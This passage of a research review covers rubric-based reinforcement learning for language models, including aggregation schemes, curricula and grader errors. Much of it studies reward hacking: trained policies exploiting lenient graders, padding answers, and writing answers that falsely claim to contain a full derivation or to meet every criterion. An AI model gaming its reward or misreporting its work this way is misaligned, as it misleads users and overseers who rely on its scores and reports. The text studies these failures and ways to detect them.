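*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that criteria with the same weight can differ greatly in difficulty. Deciding whether a baby needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning, whereas almost any language model can add a reminder about fluids. The policy will tend to earn the easy points first. A policy trained with explicit aggregation answered the HealthBench message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral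 should not be buried in text.

### Protecting the critical criterion

One remedy is a gate, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If the referral is essential, A gets 0 and B still gets 5/9. But a gate can make the reward sparse. If the policy recommends urgent assessment in 10% of its answers, a group of 16 contains no such recommendation about 19% of the time (0.9^16), and all 16 answers then get zero.

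*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a softer version, which divides the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the referral, the danger signs and the baby's age form one group and the minor items another, B scores higher, with 5/9 to A's 4/9. Asking the baby's age now earns points only in answers that also list the danger signs and recommend urgent assessment. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's points if it applies.

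The paper tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Training with the plain weighted sum raised its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' consensus criteria, which training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss, and implicit aggregation recovered nearly 40%. With the groups rewritten and failure clauses added, the model scored 35.0 on the prompt-specific criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. These results show that the way verdicts are combined matters, but even the best version scored well below the untrained model on the consensus criteria.

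Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some depend on others in only one direction. Advice on what to bring to the hospital is useful only if the answer tells the parent to go there. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a graph of such dependencies for each prompt and adjusts the criterion scores before adding them up.

### When the grader's confidence changes the weights

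The grader can also give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probable it considers "yes" than "no". This retains more information than a yes/no verdict, but it can distort the weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the gain of criterion k as

Δ_k = average score when the answer meets k − average score when it does not

and show that the criterion's real influence on the expected reward is w_k × Δ_k. Suppose the grader is hesitant about urgent referrals and scores them 0.7 when present and 0.4 when absent, while its scores for fluids are 0.95 and 0.05. The referral's influence is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and that of fluids is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The expert's threefold weight has disappeared.

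Of the corrections Fan and colleagues tried, capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers in a group worked best. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse, even using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in which every answer ranked correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Rounding every score to yes or no did far worse on the first dataset, at 31.41%, because it produces many ties and this measure counts a tie as an error.

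### The main Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI released *Rubrics as Rewards* in July 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts from public datasets. Half of the medical prompts concerned diagnosis, and the scientific ones were mostly physics and chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt from the dataset's reference answer. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric but averaged only 7.5.

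The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training. It trained for 300 steps, writing 16 answers per prompt, which GPT-4o-mini graded. For comparison, the team trained the same model with two rewards that used no rubric. In direct scoring, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without further guidance. In reference-based scoring, it also saw the reference answer.

The tests were 1,000 HealthBench conversations and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues report in the ICLR version that the best rubric method improved on direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains. The first version gave 28% and 13%, and its full results show how many points such percentages represent:

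| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| None (the developer's instruction-trained version) | 23.6% | 36.0% |
| Direct scoring | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Reference-based scoring | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Explicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1% | 38.6% |
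| Implicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9% | 36.6% |

On HealthBench, the 28% relative gain over direct scoring is 7 percentage points. The lead over reference-based scoring is only 0.4 points, and it disappears with o3-mini's rubrics. Both methods depend on the reference answer, which seems to account for most of the benefit. However, in the previous section's comparison on HealthBench's own prompts, the rubrics beat reference-based scoring by about 4 points.

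GPQA-Diamond is a useful check because answers are scored against an answer key rather than by a grader with a rubric. But it has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The best rubric method beat direct scoring by 4.5 points and reference-based scoring by 0.9, and both leads could be due to chance.

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the grader balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. This fits the infant example, where four minor items outweighed the referral under fixed weights. But they tried only one set of weights, and a better set or a gate might have narrowed the gap.

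No expert wrote any of the training rubrics in these experiments. The expertise came from the reference answers, which people or stronger models could write, and from the physicians' criteria in the HealthBench test. The experiments therefore did not test how much an expert's own rubric would add.

### Why rubrics help small graders most

Without a rubric, a model grading a medical answer has to work out what a good answer would contain and then check whether this one contains it. A rubric supplies those criteria. A small model may not come up with the criterion that a young baby with a fever needs urgent assessment, but it can probably check whether an answer recommends it. A large model can come up with more of the criteria itself, so a rubric helps it less.

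*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a second benefit of explicit aggregation. If the grader's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out. For example, if each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the reward's error is 0.30 with a single yes/no verdict and 0.13 with the infant rubric's weighted sum. Errors shared across criteria, such as those caused by a tendency to accept confident answers, do not cancel out.

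Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different graders and compared implicit aggregation with direct scoring:

| Grader | With rubrics | Direct scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |

The smallest grader gained most, but the gain doesn't shrink steadily with size, so the table's evidence that smaller graders gain more depends heavily on one model. The paper's test with approved and altered answers, described earlier, is better evidence for this pattern. Both experiments used a single overall rating, so the gains can't come from errors cancelling across separate verdicts. The knowledge in the rubric is the more likely explanation.

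### Introducing criteria gradually

In the experiments so far, the policy trains on the full rubric at every step. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight and the older ones share the other half equally, so with four active criteria, the three older ones have a weight of 1/6 each.

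The method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers in the group on each active criterion. An answer's reward for a criterion is the share of other answers it beats. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

The interval of 100 steps came from an experiment in fiction writing. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the policy kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the goal before further training on the old one lowers overall quality. In the final human evaluation, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

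For fiction, the comparisons contributed more than the curriculum. On one benchmark, the full method won 73.9% of contests against the starting model. It won 69.6% without the curriculum and 55.7% without the pairwise comparisons. On HealthBench it was the other way round. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B there with 13 general criteria, adding one every 50 steps, and report these improvements over the starting model:

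| Training method | All HealthBench criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | 13.52% | 10.52% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparisons | 14.60% | 25.38% |

The researchers suggest that absolute scores already work well for medical criteria because these criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than whether a story has a clear plot. The curriculum's large lead on the consensus criteria calls for some caution, because the training criteria suited this test unusually well. The researchers built their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, and both sets cover recurring situations.

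The exact order of the criteria seems to matter little in this method. Runs with three random orders won between 73.9% and 81.0% of the fiction contests, no worse than the original run. Order did affect the results for Lan and colleagues, who sorted HealthBench's criteria into five classes, including accuracy, completeness and communication, and trained on one class at a time. The results may differ because they drop each class from the reward when they move to the next, whereas the rubric curriculum keeps earlier criteria.

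Training on one class of rubric criteria at a time raised HealthBench scores by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues explain this with a proof that averaging several classes reduces the variance of the reward. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. But the version of GRPO they describe divides by the reward's standard deviation, so the advantages have the same spread either way. They also argue, more convincingly, that while a policy trains only on accuracy, it cannot make up for inaccurate answers by making them more complete.

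Other methods change the criteria during training. *AMARIS* (2026) adds harder ones when rewards level off, but keeps a core set unchanged. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria as the policy's mistakes change, and had revised 45.2% of those for HealthBench by the end of training. Using the final rubric from the start raised the score on a difficult part of HealthBench only from 8.83 to 9.04, while making the revisions one after another raised it to 13.02. The final rubric was evidently not much better in itself, so the benefit came from matching the criteria to the policy's mistakes at the time.

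### Helping the policy find better answers

A reward can only reinforce what appears in the answers the policy writes. If all 16 answers to the parent leave out the urgent referral, no weighting of the criteria can reinforce it.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rubric to produce such answers. The method groups criteria from many prompts into shared capabilities and estimates how well the policy does on each. If the weakest capability for a prompt rarely appears in the sampled answers, the policy generates half of the next group with guidance towards words that a description of that capability would suggest. The update still treats every answer as a reply to the original prompt, but corrects for how unlikely the answer would have been without guidance. The guidance stops once the capability has improved enough. The researchers report gains of up to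 7.43 points over the starting model on science questions.

An earlier method, RuscaRL, shows the policy parts of the rubric and gradually withdraws them on a schedule. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, RuscaRL scored 31.9 on HealthBench with Qwen3-4B, the same as ordinary rubric training. So this kind of help does not always improve the final policy.

Wang and colleagues add a training stage before reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer without the rubric, and a larger teacher model that has the rubric computes its own probabilities for each next token. The policy learns to match these probabilities, so it gets guidance on every token of its own answers rather than one reward for each whole answer. Ordinary rubric-based reinforcement learning follows.

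They compared this with the usual preparation, supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates complete answers that the teacher wrote with the rubric in view. The figures are HealthBench scores after rubric training, from a grader that had to quote supporting text for criteria about an answer's content:

| Preparation before rubric training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
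| None | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| Imitating complete answers | 61.2% | 60.7% | 52.6% |
| Matching the teacher token by token | 63.2% | 67.3% | 63.4% |

Token-by-token matching helped all three models, while imitation made the Llama model worse than it was with no preparation. In the Qwen2.5-3B runs that Wang and colleagues examined, imitation made the policy's word choices less varied, which may have given GRPO fewer distinct answers to compare. They caution that variety alone does not explain the difference. Token-by-token matching also needs a much larger teacher whose token probabilities the developer can read. The teachers here had 32 and 70 billion parameters and came from the same model families as the policies.

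Fine-tuning on example answers, without any reinforcement learning, can sometimes beat rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B scored 35.1 on HealthBench after fine-tuning on a public set of example answers, compared with 31.9 after ordinary rubric training, although it did worse on medical exam questions (59.5 against 62.6). Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite on HealthBench, where fine-tuning on expert answers reached only 20.4%, below even direct scoring. The two studies used different models and example answers, so the quality of the examples may explain the difference. A developer who already has good reference answers can fine-tune on them first with little extra work, then test whether rubric training improves the result.

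## When the model that grades makes mistakes

Every rubric reward depends on a grader's verdicts about which criteria are met, and some of those verdicts are wrong. A verdict counts as an error if a stronger grader or an expert would reverse it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards and concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

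Random errors do limited harm. If a grader wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability a and wrongly refuses a met one with probability b, its average mark is

a + (1 − a − b) × true mark

where the true mark is 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant a cancels out and the errors only shrink the difference between good and bad answers. With a and b both at 10%, meeting a criterion adds 0.8 to the average mark instead of 1. The policy learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. In one experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards.

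Errors that the policy can trigger by what it writes are far more dangerous. In another experiment, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python" reached an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that rubric graders err mostly by accepting too much, which makes them vulnerable to this problem.

### How a policy comes to exploit an error

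GRPO can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that triggers it and the grader accepts that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two frequencies to predict which error a policy will exploit first:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the grader wrongly accepts it

Suppose 5% of a policy's answers contain a vague warning where the criterion requires a specific one, and the grader accepts the vague warning 40% of the time. The policy then gets undeserved credit for the warning in 2% of its answers. If the grader accepts a string of nonsense 95% of the time, but the string appears in only one answer in 10,000, the policy gets undeserved credit for it in about 0.01% of its answers. The policy will probably exploit the vague warning first.

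This prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs in which a policy took up an error. The error that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. However, Lyu and colleagues tested a small model on mathematics, with graders that checked final answers and used no rubrics. They also had to teach the model the patterns beforehand, because it almost never produced them on its own.

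The policy exploited the grader only on hard prompts. If the grader accepts a share q of a group's answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q), which is 2.0 when q is 0.2 and 0.75 when q is 0.64. An undeserved reward therefore changes the policy more on questions it usually gets wrong, which may be common in a specialised field.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known errors into a rubric grader to see when a policy starts exploiting them. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing, and recorded the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight settings, the policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. The total reward then kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In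 the other two settings, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers, since training then reinforced both. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. A bonus of 0.5 is much cruder than most natural grader errors, so these runs show how exploitation develops but not how common it is.

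### One grader for training and three for checking

The most detailed measurements with natural errors come from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each run, one grader supplied the reward. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked test answers against the same criteria, but the policy never trained on the panel's verdicts. Both scores used the same prompts, answers, rubrics and weights, so any gap between them came from the graders.

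The researchers compared a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they measured how often each grader agreed with the panel's majority:

| Training grader | Field | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
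| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The reward depends on the criteria the grader accepts, but the percentages are shares of all criteria, which makes the weak grader look better than it is. Suppose the panel accepts 30 of 100 medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini would reject about 7 of those and accept about 10 that the panel rejects, so about 10 of the 33 it accepts, or 30%, would be wrong.

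Agreement measured before training also overstates how accurate the grader will be later, because the policy's answers change during training. The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore examined what the policy gained during training. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

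exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. For example, a policy might gain credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three models reject the first and only two reject the second, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The second criterion does not count as an error because the panel was split, so the measure is conservative if the panel's verdicts are sound.

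With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies had the same problem. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

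The rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting errors any faster. If the policy gains credit for 60 criteria by meeting them and 40 through grading errors in one interval, then 20 and 40 in a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Answers also vary between checkpoints, so a borderline criterion can lose its credit, regain it and count as new again.

The scores give firmer evidence of harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which used physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The fall erased about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports 25%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still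 at 0.316 at step 450. The late decline is small and each setting had only one run, but the final gap of nearly 0.04 between the policies trained with the two graders is more convincing.

### Three types of error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each error had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The table gives the three types that emerged, with invented examples:

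| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Asks for the baby's age and temperature | Asks only for the age |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | Warns that unpaid rent could invalidate the notice | Tells the tenant to leave everything in order |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | Says that the notice must reach the landlord by 14 March | Explains that leases set deadlines for notices |

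These are ordinary weaknesses in an answer, not strange tricks. A policy learning to write about leases will often produce half-complete and vague statements, so by the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, their exposure is high.

Each type of error's share of the total varied little during training, across fields or between graders. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The grading prompt explicitly told both models to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, but both still made the mistake of giving credit for partly met criteria.

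This limits Mehta and colleagues' advice against splitting criteria too finely. A deadline and the action due by then still belong in one criterion, but the baby's age and temperature are separate questions, and giving each its own criterion removes one chance for the grader to make a mistake.

The classification may hide other causes. The prompt required GPT-5.4 to give the structural reason for each failure without mentioning medical content. If a grader accepted a wrong dose because it lacked the medical knowledge to spot the mistake, GPT-5.4 might have recorded only that the grader failed to check the exact claim. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and the prompt was written on the assumption that the panel was right.

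### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

A policy can also earn credit by describing a good answer instead of writing one. In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues found this in a policy that first learned to imitate complete answers from a teacher instructed to maximise the rubric score. The policy then had rubric training on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The policy's answer included claims that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, and the grader gave it full marks. Another policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

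By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the policy's answers. The researchers had the same grader, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged answers with instructions to ignore claims of compliance and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and checking that the quotations contained real content removed only another two points. So the grader could recognise most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

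The exploitation had also made the reward sparse. At step 600, all eight answers in the group received full rubric credit for 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric could no longer be used to distinguish a real derivation from one that was only claimed.

The result was very different when the policy had first learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on the policy's own answers, as described in the previous section. After the same rubric training, the keyword search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that imitation taught the other policy to copy the teacher's claims of compliance, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. This fits the idea of exposure, since the same grader did far more harm to a policy that already produced the pattern.

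In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy still learned to exploit the grader after imitation. It wrote outlines that told the reader to "discuss" a point or "provide" an example. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The two starting points may differ somewhat less than these figures indicate. Only flagged answers received the stricter grading, so nearly all answers from the better policy kept their original marks. On separate test questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with a similar strict procedure. The 3-billion-parameter policy scored 0.682 after imitation and 0.735 after token matching, and the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.815 and 0.829. Those answers may come from different points in training, and GPT-4o-mini may have missed some of the exploitation.

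### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a grader. Their self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's writing without the rubric has come to match what it would write with the rubric.

For each of 300 test prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, once with the rubric and once without:

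gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A typical token is then about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap should move towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both quantities rise early in training, which alone would produce a high correlation, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or widened again. The training grader's score was no use as a warning, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

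Two checks make the signal more credible. In the medical run with the weak grader, panel scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, which suggests that the gap doesn't close simply because those answers get worse. Answer length grew most in the runs where the gap stalled, which suggests that longer answers didn't distort the signal either.

The practical benefit was modest in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, while stopping at the training grader's own peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. A developer also has to train past the peak to recognise it. Because the gap is one average over all the answers, it doesn't show which criterion the grader misjudges.

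The signal also depends on how accurately the policy interprets the rubric. If the policy treats asking the baby's age as enough to satisfy a criterion about age and temperature, it will make the same mistake with the rubric in view, and the gap can close even though the criterion is unmet. The signal can't reveal anything the rubric omits, because its target is the rubric itself. The tests covered one model family in medicine and science, and none of the policies had learned to claim compliance beforehand.

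### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. They compared it with experts' pass and fail labels on 200 prompts, about 3,200 labels in each field, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The three panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
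| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B was about as good as the panel's members by the experts' standard, so the panel may be wrong when all three members disagree with it. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured with the strong grader may therefore not be exploitation. The panel's judgment of GPT-4o-mini is more convincing because the experts also ranked that grader lower and the HealthBench scores moved in the same direction.

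Requiring all three models to agree gives less protection than three independent experts would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier graders provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The experts in this check also judged answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which no one had trained against these rubrics. A policy being trained against them may find wording that fools the whole panel. The survey describes one experiment in which policies trained against reasoning models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model used for checking.

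### Earlier results that relied on GPT-4o-mini

These findings weaken some of the evidence for rubric training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) used GPT-4o-mini both to give the training reward and to grade the HealthBench answers. If a policy learned to write vague warnings that GPT-4o-mini accepts as specific ones, its reward and its HealthBench score would both rise. So the reported HealthBench scores are probably somewhat too high.

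Part of the rubrics' seven-point lead over direct scoring may also come from a closer match between training and test. A policy trained on direct scores learns to earn a good overall rating from GPT-4o-mini, while one trained on rubrics learns what GPT-4o-mini counts as meeting a criterion, which is closer to what the test measures. If this match helped, explicit aggregation should have benefited most, because it gives a separate reward for each credited criterion, but it did worse than implicit aggregation.

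Some of the improvement is almost certainly real. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader had gained nearly eight points on HealthBench by step 200 when a different model graded its answers. The multiple-choice science results are also largely safe from this problem, because they depend mainly on an answer key.

Small differences on HealthBench are the most doubtful, including the 1.1-point gap between the policies trained with generated rubrics and with physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded both policies, but its errors may not cancel out, because a rubric with more compound criteria gives it more chances to award undeserved credit. Regrading the same answers with a stronger model and a few physicians would show how much of each lead remains.

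### Making errors harder to exploit

Using a stronger grader in training had the largest measured effect, but it cost more. Instructions can also help, as the regrading by Wang and colleagues showed, but those instructions covered forms of exploitation that the researchers had already noticed. Requiring the grader to quote supporting text should work best against empty claims and unstated content. It helps less with half-met criteria, because the grader can quote the half that is met.

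*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the reward instead. Its experiments with medical and science rubrics also found that a policy learned to satisfy its training grader without writing better answers. The method randomly removes some criteria at each step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining ones. Removing 30% to 50% worked best, and according to the paper this makes the reward harder to exploit while keeping the training score close to its usual level. The method may help most when the grader's errors are confined to a few criteria, because a grader that accepts vague statements on every criterion will still reward them on those that remain.

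Experts can check the grader without reading every answer. At intervals during training, a developer could randomly sample 100 criteria the grader has newly marked as met and ask a specialist whether the answers meet them. If the grader was wrong on 40, its estimated error rate on such criteria is 40%, give or take about ten percentage points. The sample is too small to track small changes, but it can distinguish a grader that is usually right from one whose errors the policy is learning to exploit.

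## When the rubric leaves things out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give a high reward to a poor answer. The lease rubric described earlier awards 17 points for the notice deadline, a warning about unpaid rent and a delivery method that leaves proof. An answer could earn all 17 even if it ran to ten pages, put the deadline on page eight and misstated the law on deposits, because no criterion covers those faults. Making the grader more accurate does not fix a rubric gap like this, where the rubric omits an aspect of quality or gives it too little weight.

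### The same panel with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric gaps in the medical model they had trained with their stronger grader. A panel of three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. (The paper's detailed counts, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.) In 70% of the cases with a clear winner both times, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

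When the panel judged without the rubric, it also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect, and each of the three panel members rated them lower overall. No doctors compared the answers. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions may have widened the gap in ratings, because the two models differ in much the same way.

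Using a stronger grader in training reduced the loss of overall quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in science with the strong grader, where the fall was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

### Rubrics mostly reward inclusion

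Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every way it might mislead or ramble.

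The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, some of which have many requirements. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces one for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. They include using two synonyms for the condition at least twice each, listing at least three anatomical factors and adding a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Two other criteria require a brief answer that keeps to the age range. A policy that ignores those two and meets the other 14 still gets most of the reward.

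In the medical run with the strong grader, the weighted share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For safety disclaimers alone, it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the researchers compared different checkpoints on the same prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors on average and one with 50 contains five. The panel's correctness scale counted errors, so it would penalise the longer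 answer even though the error rate is the same. That seems fair, because a patient may act on any of the five errors.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. The panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it had the physicians' rubrics, and the original on 57% when it didn't. The rubrics may have favoured the trained model less often because physicians put 22.5% of the weight on avoidance. That weighting can't explain why the panel also objected less to the trained model when it had no rubric, since the model never trained on the physicians' criteria. HealthBench's prompts may suit longer answers better.

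This evidence is correlational, and each setting had one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy on rubrics with more weight on avoidance, which would have tested their explanation directly.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to missing criteria. The policies it studied were trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics. The paper calls the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria "coverage" and the score on the physicians' consensus criteria "appropriateness".

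As described earlier, training Qwen3-4B with the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. For the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who watches only for a decline late in training would miss it.

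The researchers also found the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. A policy could therefore gain about six points by dropping the advice and naming one more item. A developer could run the same check on a new rubric at little expense.

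### Length, grader and drift

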